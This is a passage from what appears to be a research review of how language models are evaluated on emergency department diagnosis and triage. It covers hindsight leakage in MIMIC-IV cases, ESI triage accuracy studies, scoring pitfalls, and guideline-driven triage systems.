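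The summary raised accuracy by about 14 points over the arrival record, and the discharge history raised it by about 20. Adding vital signs and past illnesses to the complaint improved accuracy by almost nothing. A simple word-counting program trained on real cases gained nothing from them either, so the weakness of the models may not be the reason.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether format explained the gaps, since the arrival record is a list and the summary is a narrative. They had Qwen2.5-14B rewrite the arrival record as a narrative, which added only 1.5 points. A fifth model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, showed even larger gaps. A different prompt shrank the gaps to 10 points for the summary and 7 for the discharge history, so the size of the effect depends partly on the prompt's wording.

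They found the gap while exploring the data, after several planned tests had failed, and findings like that often disappear when the analysis is repeated. So they chose a criterion in advance (both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least five points wide) and ran the same four models on patients they had set aside. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. This is good evidence that the effect did not arise by chance in the first sample, but the second group came from the same hospital and was selected in the same way.

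The gap narrowed when models could order tests. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters could request up to eight real test results before answering. They averaged 30.7% when they started from the arrival record, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. Only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B swapped places in the ranking. A benchmark with cases that give away the answer may therefore still be useful for choosing between models, at least when they differ as much as these did. Its absolute scores are a poor guide to how often a model would be right in an emergency department.

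### Clues that don't name the disease

Deleting the diagnosis terms lowered every score by three to five points, but the gaps remained. Zhu and colleagues show why with an invented example. A 68-year-old woman with a history of high blood pressure and osteoarthritis arrives feeling weak, with a pulse of 112, low blood pressure and no pain. She could have an infection, dehydration, a heart problem or bleeding. The summary of the same admission adds that she has had black, tarry stools for two days, feels lightheaded on standing and takes ibuprofen every day for her knee.

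A doctor would call those stools melena. The blackness comes from digested blood, so the word points to bleeding in the stomach or upper bowel almost as directly as the diagnosis would, and the ibuprofen suggests the cause. A filter that searches for "gastrointestinal hemorrhage" would leave "melena" in the text. The word-counting program gave "melena" more weight than any other word for that group. For a blocked bowel, the top word was "flatus", because doctors record whether such patients are still passing gas.

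The check for diagnosis names rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. Replacing such words with a placeholder, a common practice, made the leak slightly worse. The word-counting program's accuracy on the summaries rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the blanks gave it a new clue. Zhu and colleagues recommend deleting the words instead.

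A discharge summary can also give away the answer through what it leaves out. At half past eight, Ruth's doctor had four diagnoses in mind, and Ruth may have mentioned a tight chest or a sore shoulder that pointed towards her heart. Whoever writes her discharge summary knows that her heart was fine and has little reason to include either symptom, and a filter can't detect the omission.

### Why the gap is an upper bound

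The woman with the black stools might have described them when she arrived, or only when a doctor, worried by a low blood count, asked. The discharge summary doesn't show which, so part of the gap is information that an emergency doctor could have legitimately obtained by talking to the patient.

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the arrival record and $c$ its accuracy on the benchmark text. Let $b$ be its accuracy on a note that the emergency doctor wrote at the time. Then

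$$c-a=(b-a)+(c-b)$$

Here $b-a$ is the value of an ordinary conversation and examination, and $c-b$ is the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV has no such note, so nobody can calculate $b$ from it. If the note brought the four models to 35%, hindsight would explain about 5 points of the 14-point gap for the summaries. If it added nothing, hindsight would explain all 14. As long as the note doesn't make the models worse, hindsight can't explain more than the whole gap, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound.

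The arrival record leaves out the patient's regular medicines, which a nurse would often know, and this widens the gap for a reason unrelated to hindsight. But the record's list of past illnesses comes from the discharge summary, so it could contain some hindsight, which would narrow the gap. This probably matters little, because the models did just as well when given only the complaint.

A sizeable share of the summary's benefit probably comes from information the patient could have given, rather than from leaked answers. The summary helped most with diagnoses such as a blocked bowel (48 points) and heart failure (32 points), whose symptoms a patient can often describe on arrival. It did not help when the complaint was nearly the same as the diagnosis, as with headache or vomiting.

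The results also may not apply to current frontier models. All the models tested date from 2024, and the four in the table have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. A frontier model might get more out of the arrival record, which would narrow the gap, or make better use of the clues in the summary, which would widen it. Among the six models that could order tests, the gap showed no clear trend with size.

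### The simulators leaked very little

To test whether simulators leak the diagnosis, Zhu and colleagues trained a statistical program to guess the diagnosis group from real laboratory results, then gave it results that simulators had invented. Leakage would make the invented results point to the right group more strongly than the real ones, but they never did. Adding the diagnosis to a simulator's input improved the program's accuracy by at most 1.4 points across five simulators.

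One likely reason is that the history already gave the simulators most of the answer. The word-counting program picked the right group in 55.9% of cases from the discharge history alone, while a judge that read all the real examination results did so in 40.0%.

The invented results in fact carried too little information. Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the real signal survived:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\bar p_{\text{simulated}}-\tfrac{1}{50}}{\bar p_{\text{real}}-\tfrac{1}{50}}$$

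Each $\bar p$ is the average probability that the judge gives to the correct group, and guessing would give 1/50. Retention is 1 if the invented results are as informative as the real ones and 0 if they are uninformative. General-purpose LLMs with written instructions, the SDBench approach, scored between 0.16 and 0.62, depending on the model and the judge. Simulators trained on real records, the DiagGym approach, scored between 0.70 and 0.84.

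One exception comes from a small analysis, added later, of 175 cases in eight groups that blood and urine tests usually settle, such as kidney failure. In these cases, a 32-billion-parameter model had the right answer among its first five 9.1 percentage points more often when the simulator knew the history and the diagnosis than when it knew only the complaint, though the uncertainty is wide (1.7 to 16.6 points). Real patients often have a normal value where the textbook predicts an abnormal one. The fully informed simulator changed 61% of these to the textbook value, compared with 39% for the simulator that knew only the complaint, which plausibly explains the model's better results.

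Zhu and colleagues wrote down the hypothesis and the pass mark for all five simulator tests before running them, and reported that none showed leakage. But they tested only laboratory results. An invented scan report is free text, which has far more room for a hint about the answer than a potassium level does.

### Freezing the record at the moment of the decision

Researchers can prevent some leakage by showing the model only what staff could see when they made the decision. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing and freezing that view. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in admission, cutting off each record at the time of admission.

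Cutting a record off at the time of a decision can still let in later information, because MIMIC-IV stores both the time of a scan and the time its report became readable. For radiology, the typical delay between them is 1.8 hours. If Ruth had a scan at 9:30 and the report arrived at 11:15, a filter on scan time would include the report, though nobody could read it when her doctor asked for a bed at 11:00. The main version of *EarlyDx* filters on scan time. Switching to report time removed 19.3% of the radiology reports, and the F1 score of the model trained on the benchmark fell from 0.546 to 0.512, a modest drop that is far smaller than the HindAudit gap.

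The answers can also contain hindsight. Li, Guo and colleagues had an LLM check whether the evidence available at admission supported 242,729 diagnoses that the hospital had billed for the emergency visits. The LLM found no support for 30.4% of them, for example because a laboratory culture confirmed the diagnosis only later. The researchers excluded these diagnoses from the scoring because a model should not be penalized for missing them.

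Examination findings need the same care, because one discharge summary can describe the patient both on arrival and at discharge. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) splits MIMIC's discharge summaries into a dataset of labelled fields that separate the two examinations. It used this dataset to rebuild the MIMIC-CDM cases without the later findings, and every model did at least as well as on the original cases.

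However, a time limit does not remove the doctors' thinking from the record. Ruth's blood test for pancreatitis is in her file because a physician already suspected it. A model can use the test order as a clue even before the result arrives. That is acceptable when testing a tool that gives a second opinion, but it overstates the value of a tool meant to flag a disease before anyone suspects it.

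### One hospital in Boston

Almost everything above comes from one American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. According to PhysioNet, MIMIC-IV covers people who came to the hospital's emergency department or one of its intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. Version 3.1 holds 546,028 hospital stays by 223,452 people, according to Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* documentation. The sample is huge, but it reflects one hospital's patients, tests, abbreviations and billing habits, and some of the records are 18 years old.

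Researchers use MIMIC because it is available. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* reviewed 22 studies, 10 of which used a version of it. Hager and colleagues point out that models have an advantage on these records, because both the records and most LLM training text are in English and lean towards American practice. They say it is unknown whether their results would hold in other languages or under other guidelines.

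One of the few direct comparisons runs in the opposite direction. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, researchers trained a Mistral model to identify existing illnesses in notes from a hospital in Bern, then tested it on 250 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries without further training. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The drop is small, but finding illnesses that a doctor has already written down is one of the easier tasks for an LLM, so the result doesn't show that performance on diagnosis or triage would drop as little on another hospital's records.

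Models can be tested elsewhere. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten frontier models on patients at a large hospital in a low- or middle-income country, and expert panels judged the answers. But this study also covers only one hospital, and the researchers could not get data from others.

### Models that may have seen the records

MIMIC has been available for years, and text derived from it circulates widely. If a model was trained on some of this text, it could recall a patient's diagnosis instead of working it out. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not disclose the training data of GPT-5 or its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and that either may have learned from MIMIC-III, the previous version of the database.

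Models can memorise medical text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined models after further training on medical material, including the records of more than 13,000 inpatients in the Yale New Haven system, and found significantly more memorisation than in general text. Researchers deliberately trained these models on such records, whereas outsiders can only probe commercial models for signs of memorisation.

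Li, Guo and colleagues cut radiology reports off halfway through the findings and asked three models to continue them. They counted how often a run of ten tokens exactly matched the real ending. They also checked for matches with a random report from the same hospital, because radiologists reuse stock phrases. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-550B never matched the real ending. GPT-5.5 matched it on 6.3% of the runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 3.2%, and neither matched the random report. The longest match was twelve tokens, short enough to be a stock phrase, so the test can't show whether the models had memorised the reports.

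The paper gives two reasons to think that memorisation didn't explain the results. Nemotron, which showed no sign of recall, was not the weakest of the untrained models. And a model that remembered the patients should be able to name diagnoses that the record doesn't state, yet the models found at most 31% of these, compared with up to 65% of the diagnoses that appear word for word in the input. But these percentages conflict with others in the same paper, which reports that GPT-5.5 found 77% and Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of the two kinds of diagnosis combined. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both of its parts, so the two sets of figures must come from different ways of counting. Until that difference is explained, they are weak evidence about memorisation.

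Newly written cases, or records from a hospital that has never shared its data, would be a much stronger safeguard than any probe.

### Which models the rules allow

The stricter notice that PhysioNet issued in September 2025 is still the current rule on sending MIMIC records to outside models, since PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) listed nothing newer on language models in late November 2026. A cloud provider must not keep the data, train on it or let staff review it. Researchers have to verify this themselves, because PhysioNet doesn't check or endorse any provider. PhysioNet also warns that a "zero data retention" promise may not be enough if the service still logs or caches what it receives. Researchers who can't confirm that a provider meets these conditions may not send it the records.

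Teams have interpreted these rules very differently. Li, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through Microsoft's Azure with human review turned off, and Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's own service under a contract that prohibits data storage. They sent only the 6,975 test cases to these services and used open-weight models on their own machines for all bulk processing, including scoring.

Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, compared 21 models on 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions, mostly through Azure, Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic. Their paper came out a month before the new notice, so they followed PhysioNet's looser 2023 guidance. They also used the Canadian company Cohere, reasoning that its service meets US health privacy law and does not train on the data. They report that Cohere stores the data on Google's cloud, so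 the same experiment would now seem to break the rule on retention.

Zhu and colleagues chose not to send any data to outside services, which is stricter than the rules require. Their study, the most careful one of hindsight leakage, therefore includes no commercial models.

The rules also affect who can do the research. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Hong Kong, Russia and several other places from certain controlled datasets, to comply with US Justice Department rules on sensitive personal data. In June 2026 it warned everyone else to expect significant delays in getting access approved, because of staffing changes.

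Zhu and colleagues say they will release their code, so a team with approved access and a suitable contract could still run the missing experiment, testing a current frontier model on the four versions of each case. But separating hindsight from ordinary history-taking would require records from a hospital that keeps the notes its emergency doctors write when patients arrive.

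## Judging urgency and choosing a department

Hindsight leakage is less of a problem when testing models on triage than on diagnosis, because staff record the complaint, vital signs and urgency level within minutes of arrival. Researchers have therefore been able to test models on tens of thousands of real visits. They score the models against the urgency level that staff chose, which is often wrong.

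### The four questions of the ESI

A nurse who uses the Emergency Severity Index asks four questions in order:

- Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused, drowsy or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
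- If the patient needs two or more, are any vital signs in the danger zone? If not, the level is 3. If so, the nurse considers level 2.

Blood and urine tests together count as one resource. Each type of scan, fluids through a drip and a specialist's opinion also count as one each, but a repeat prescription doesn't count. For an adult, the danger zone is a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%.

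The last question moved Ruth from level 3 to level 2. Levels 3 to 5 depend on what the doctors are expected to order, so a hospital that orders scans readily will have fewer patients at level 4.

### How often staff get it wrong

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US hospitals between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that staff mistriaged about a third of the patients and identified only 66% of the critically ill.

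Reported triage accuracy in other countries ranges from similar to much better. According to the review *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (2022), several studies found accuracy of around 60%, with about 23% of patients under-triaged. In South Korea, experts who re-read the records disagreed with the staff's triage level in only 14.7% of cases, and a similar study in Brazil found 17%. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in how each team determined the correct level.

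Under-triage delays care, though not always by much. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients with a bleed around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack. Doctors ordered medication 33 minutes later for under-triaged patients with a torn aorta, and 18 minutes later for those with a bleed around the brain. Scan orders came only 9 and 2 minutes later, respectively. Under-triaged heart attack patients had no significant delay in heart tracings or blood tests, probably because departments quickly do a tracing for anyone who might be having a heart attack.

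This limits what a comparison with staff can show. When a model and a nurse disagree, the nurse may be wrong, and a model that always agreed with staff would repeat their mistakes.

### Seven models on 39,375 visits

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran seven LLMs on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Emergency physicians do the triage there and train in the ESI every year. The researchers turned each record into a short English text with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. They used a single prompt to ask for an ESI level, one of 15 clinics and whether to admit the patient. They told the models to apply the ESI algorithm but did not state its rules.

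| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average shift towards urgency (levels) | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 | 2.1% |
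| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 | 3.8% |

In their abstract, Nedos and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.467 and a raw accuracy of 61.7% for both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4. No model in the detailed results has that accuracy, and the comparison on matched patients puts Claude 0.074 below DeepSeek, so the figures in the table are probably correct.

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek matched the physicians far more often. This may be because Gemini's misses were smaller or because it used the ends of the scale more. DeepSeek also gave the most unusable answers, such as clinics that don't exist, and the researchers left these out of the scoring. If those answers counted as wrong, its exact agreement would fall to about 54%, still the highest of the seven.

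On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, but the models were not consistently as cautious about admission. GPT-5 Thinking mostly erred by sending home patients whom the physicians had admitted, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the admissions. Qwen identified 79% but would also have admitted 43% of the patients who went home. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best balance between missed and unnecessary admissions (kappa about 0.46) but still missed a quarter of the admissions.

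Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, ran a similar test on 16,107 consecutive adults who walked into a German university hospital between October 2023 and February 2024 and whose ESI levels nurses had set. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and most models showed moderate agreement or worse. A model reached substantial agreement (0.747) only when the prompt led it through the algorithm step by step. Benning and colleagues say this is close to the reported agreement between human raters, and that the structure of the prompt seemed to matter more than the choice or size of the model. If so, the Greek prompt, which named the algorithm without explaining it, may have lowered the accuracy of all seven models.

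Most of the German models were also overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ran from 10 to 36 percentage points.

### Choosing a department

The same models did better at choosing a clinic. In Thessaloniki, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same clinic as the physician, out of 15, for 67.1% of patients (kappa 0.619), followed by DeepSeek at 66.8% and Gemini at 64.5%. GPT-5 Instant was again far behind, with a kappa of 0.229.

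Claude's F1 score was 0.87 for ophthalmology, 0.85 for paediatrics and 0.81 for ear, nose and throat. An eye complaint or a child's age is a clear clue to the right department. Scores were lower for cardiology (0.74) and neurology (0.71), and much lower for the fast track, which treats minor problems (0.24), and the shock room, which treats the sickest patients (0.19). Choosing either of the last two requires judging severity, and Claude sent many patients who needed them to internal medicine instead.

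The score for orthopaedics was 0.02, but this is weak evidence about medical knowledge. The hospital has no orthopaedics department and handles only a few urgent cases, yet the prompt listed orthopaedics as an option. A model could sensibly have sent a broken wrist there and been marked wrong. A hospital that wanted to use a model to choose departments would have to tell it how the hospital works.

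Local arrangements may also explain the weakest German result. Benning and colleagues asked models whether each patient belonged in the emergency department or the urgent care practice, and no model's kappa exceeded 0.30. The right choice depends on what the practice can treat.

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures for choosing a specialty, on 2,000 MIMIC-IV cases. Models could name three specialties, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got at least one right for 88.6% of patients. MIMIC-IV does not record which specialist a patient should see, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the reference answers, working from the discharge diagnoses. Four clinicians reviewed a sample of these answers and rated 81.5% correct and most of the rest acceptable. The reference answers are therefore reasonable, but they favour models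 that tend to answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet does, and all the models tested were Claude models. Their scores all fell between 86% and 89%, so the test barely distinguished them.

None of these tasks is the same as the unit assignment in IPDS, where the answer is a type of intensive care unit.

### A scoring rule that rewards "level 2"

Gaber and colleagues also tested the models' urgency ratings and diagnoses on the same cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the nurse's ESI level for 64.4% of patients, and a version that could search 30 million research abstracts did so for 65.8%. Including vital signs raised Claude's score by only two percentage points. At least one of Claude's three diagnoses was correct for 82.1% of patients, as judged by another copy of the model. Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that the hindsight problem applies here too, because the case histories came from physicians' notes.

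They also report range accuracy, a looser score that accepts a rating one level too urgent but never one that is not urgent enough, so level 1 patients still need an exact match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.4%. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, rebuilt the dataset with the same method and published its make-up: 8% of patients at level 1, 46% at level 2, 45% at level 3, under 1% at level 4 and nobody at level 5. A program that answered "level 2" for everyone would have a range accuracy of 91%, better than every model in either study, but it would miss every patient who needed immediate life-saving treatment.

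In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified none of the 33 level 1 patients, rating 30 as level 2 and three as level 3. Gaber and colleagues call it crucial that their models never confused the most critical cases with the least serious, but their dataset had almost no minor cases, so the models had little chance to make that mistake.

### Triage during a conversation

In all of these tests, the model starts from a finished record. In the conversation test described earlier, Srirag and colleagues took five ratings, the first after the opening four turns, which contain the main complaint, and the others after each further quarter of the conversation. In a separate test on 50 of the conversations, the models and three clinicians could each either commit to a level or wait for more of the conversation.

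| | Completed record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Model chooses when to answer | Clinician-written, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 | 0.629 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 0.544 |
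| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 | 0.614 |
| Three clinicians | – | – | – | 0.887 to 0.943 | – |

On the 425 LLM-written conversations, no model did better when given the rest of the conversation, and two did significantly worse. Most models committed to an answer within the first half, while the clinicians tended to wait. The models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, but turning it on rarely helped and usually made the results worse. Asking for a written plan usually made them worse too. All the prompts contained the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) rules.

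The models mostly answered level 2 or 3. Srirag and colleagues had chosen about equal numbers of patients at each level, so this lowered the models' scores far more than it would have on the Boston cases, where 91% of patients are at those two levels. The kappas from this study are therefore not comparable with those from Thessaloniki or Germany. The models also agreed with one another (average kappa about 0.7) much more than with the reference, so taking a vote among them did not help.

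### Moving and removing the main complaint

Srirag and colleagues attribute the flat scores to anchoring, which is sticking with an early impression despite later evidence against it. To test this, they edited the conversations in several ways.

Deleting the first four turns lowered kappa at the first checkpoint by up to 0.21. By the end of the conversation, most of this loss had disappeared, and for three of the six models the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Deleting stretches from the first half of the conversation that followed the complaint changed almost nothing. When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end, scores stayed low until those turns appeared, then returned to normal.

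These results clearly show that the models rely on the complaint and make little use of the other information. The models seem to give the complaint too much weight wherever it appears, since they did just as well when it came last. The results are therefore weaker evidence of anchoring in the strict sense, which means sticking to whatever came first. In HindAudit's diagnosis tests, vital signs and past illnesses also added almost nothing to the complaint.

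The models could find the relevant facts when asked. Claude and GPT-5.5 picked out warning signs from the later turns, and both found the same 3.8 per patient at level 1 and 1.8 at level 5. But the information did not improve the rating. For the four open-weight models, Srirag and colleagues measured how surprised each was by the correct level:

$$S=-\ln p(\text{correct level})$$

A model that gave each of the five levels a probability of 1/5 would have a log loss of 1.61. All four models did worse than that after the opening turns, with losses from 2.22 to 8.45, which means that they were often confident in a wrong level. Further evidence made them more confident in wrong levels, and by the end of the conversation their losses had risen by between 0.74 and 1.82. Since $e^{0.74}\approx 2.1$ and $e^{1.82}\approx 6.2$, the typical probability of the correct level had fallen to between a half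 and a sixth of its starting value.

### Whether synthetic conversations are a fair test

An LLM wrote 425 of the 475 conversations because privacy rules make recordings of real triage unavailable. This matters more for some findings than for others.

All six models did better on the 50 conversations that clinicians wrote, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.63 by the end of the conversation, so the low scores come partly from the LLM-written text. More conversation didn't help here either, but 50 conversations are too few to be sure. For Gemma 4 31B, the change in kappa from start to finish could have been anything from a loss of 0.26 to a gain of 0.23.

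The comparison with clinicians is the most doubtful part. The clinicians rated only LLM-written conversations, on which the models did worst. They also agreed with the reference far better than staff do in real departments, although one had a year of emergency experience and another had three months. Having equal numbers of patients at each level makes a high kappa easier to reach, because humans usually find the extremes obvious. Each conversation was based on a record with a known ESI level, so if the LLM that wrote it was given the level, it may have made the patient more typical than a real one. The gap between 0.295 and 0.887 is too large to be entirely an artefact, but it would probably be smaller with real patients.

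*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,057 recorded triage interviews from three South Korean hospitals. Using only the words spoken, the models had to separate urgent patients (level 3 on the Korean five-level scale) from less urgent ones (levels 4 and 5). Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 73.8%, but 72% of the patients were urgent, so a program that called everyone urgent would have scored almost as well. Flash was still useful because it caught 68% of the urgent patients and correctly identified 89% of the others as less urgent. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, works out at about 0.47. When emergency physicians re-rated 50 of the cases, their agreement with the nurses was 0.79.

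These results suggest that models struggle with real conversations too. However, the recordings left out patients at the two most urgent levels, because asking for their consent would have delayed treatment, and Lee and colleagues did not test the models partway through a conversation. Nobody has yet tested whether models give too much weight to the patient's complaint in real conversations.

### Recognising an emergency and acting on it

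A model can rate urgency wrongly because it misjudges the patient, or because it judges the patient correctly but sets the threshold for emergency care in the wrong place. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate these two errors. They reused written cases from a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, asked it for a recommendation.

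Given one emergency and one other case, the models gave the emergency a higher probability of being an emergency 95% to 99% of the time. These models included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. By default, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases.

Yamin and colleagues then used the prompt to tell models how to weigh errors, for example that missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A model that follows this instruction should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above one in eleven. With ratios of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms. Other models also moved in the requested direction, though Claude moved less than asked and small models without reasoning hardly moved. How heavily a hospital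 should weigh a missed emergency is a separate question, but a model without this instruction will apply some weight of its own.

The main analysis covers only four different emergencies. It has 64 cases because each emergency appears in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex. When the researchers added textbook and borderline cases, the figure of 95% to 99% fell to 88% to 94%. The cases are also tidy written summaries that already contain the important facts.

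Srirag and colleagues found that their models rated the sickest patients too low and the least sick too high. A better threshold would probably not fix this, because stating a cost ratio shifts all the ratings in the same direction.

### Fine-tuning small models

Zhang and colleagues wanted models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so that no patient data would leave the hospital. They trained eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 60% of their 2,083 MIMIC-IV cases and compared them with two commercial models that had no extra training.

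Before training, the small models matched the nurse's ESI level for 28% to 54% of patients. Training raised Meta's Llama 3.2, with only 1 billion parameters, from 29.4% to 65.3%. The best small model after training, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, matched 66.0%, compared with 62.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That lead amounts to about 14 of the roughly 418 test patients and could be due to chance. Claude still had the higher range accuracy, 82.5% to 80.6%.

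The more useful gain was at level 1, where a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters identified eight of the 33 patients whom Claude had missed. That is still only 24% of a very small group.

The best small model scored 75.2% on choosing a specialty, compared with 71.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Claude had written the reference answers. The small models had trained on more than a thousand of those answers and could presumably match Claude's labelling habits more closely than Claude itself did when working from the patient's history. On diagnosis, where learning those habits helps less, Claude led by 74.4% to 68.8%.

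All the training and test cases came from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, so the experiment shows that a small model can quickly learn how that hospital assigns levels, including its nurses' mistakes. Another hospital could do the same with its own records, but would first need to check that its labels are accurate enough to copy.

### Following a written guideline

Another approach uses the LLM only to read and leaves the medical judgement to a guideline. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built such a system for telephone triage, where a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. US call centres already use commercial guidelines for this, each a list of yes-or-no questions ordered from the most urgent outcome to the least.

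ALLMTS works in four steps:

- GPT-5.2 reads the nurse's note and extracts the caller's age, sex and main problem.
- A search narrows 314 guidelines to a shortlist, and the model picks one.
- The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. Anything the note doesn't mention counts as no.
- A fixed rule takes the most urgent question with a "yes" and returns its outcome.

The model never chooses the outcome itself, so a supervisor can trace any recommendation to one question and one answer.

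On 566 invented cases, ALLMTS chose the right one of 14 outcomes 95% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 alone. Over-triage fell from 44% to 2%, and under-triage from 10% to 4%. On a subset of 50 cases, ALLMTS scored 98% and a panel of five expert nurses scored 94.4%. Most of the gain came from having the right guideline, since GPT-5.2 scored 90% when the researchers pasted the guideline's text into the prompt and let it decide.

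The test heavily favours the system, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The guidelines' publisher wrote each case to trigger a particular question in a particular guideline, and its editors discarded cases they could not agree on. GPT-5.2 on its own also had to guess where the publisher drew the boundaries between 14 outcomes. It scored 67% with five broad bands of urgency instead.

The advantage disappeared on other researchers' cases. ALLMTS was right on 41% of 43 cases from one earlier study and 58% of 37 from another. Over half of its errors on the 43 cases occurred when no question got a "yes" and the system returned no answer. Clinical experts judged that these cases had too little detail to settle without asking the patient more questions. Real callers often leave out details too. If Ruth phoned and nobody asked about her chest, ALLMTS would treat her as having no chest pain.

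The German result is the best independent support for the idea, since a step-by-step prompt also gave the highest agreement with real patients' cases there. But the models in the conversation test were also given the ESI rules and still made little use of what the patient said later. Written rules seem to help most once someone has asked the right questions. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown and ask the caller about it, or hand the call to a nurse.

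## Making a diagnosis from the patient's record

Published results disagree more about diagnosis than about any other hospital decision. In 2024, doctors clearly beat language models on real hospital records. In 2026, two papers in *Science* reported that models beat doctors, while a hospital in Shenzhen found that every model named the main illness correctly for fewer than 70% of its intensive care patients. The models improved over those two years, but the studies also used different tasks and scoring methods.

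### Four abdominal diseases in 2,400 patients

Hager and colleagues built MIMIC-CDM, their 2024 benchmark, from the records of 2,400 patients in Boston with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. A model started with only the patient's history. It had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans, and decide when it had enough information to make a diagnosis. In a simpler version, the researchers gave the model all the results at once.

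The models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family, did poorly even in the simpler version. On a sample of cases, the best model was right 73% of the time, while four doctors averaged 89%. Accuracy fell further when the models had to request the information, partly because they often failed to ask for examinations that guidelines recommend. Adding more results sometimes made the diagnosis worse. Putting the same results in a different order also changed the diagnosis, although the order should not affect a doctor's conclusion.

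Newer models score much higher on what appears to be the same material. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 95.4% on the abdominal task in *BRIDGE*, which has the same four diseases and 240 test cases, exactly a tenth of 2,400. That task supplies the findings and the four options, so the score shows that newer models can read a completed file but does not show whether they would order the right tests.

### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

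The best-known result in favour of the models comes from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, randomly selected 76 emergency patients and asked two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) for a second opinion on each. The study used the hospital's records, with the notes as staff had written them.

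Each participant could list up to five diagnoses at each of three points: at triage, after the emergency physician's first assessment, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. For Ruth, these points would be the nurse's note, the physician's working diagnosis and the request for a bed. Two other attending physicians graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the true diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct.

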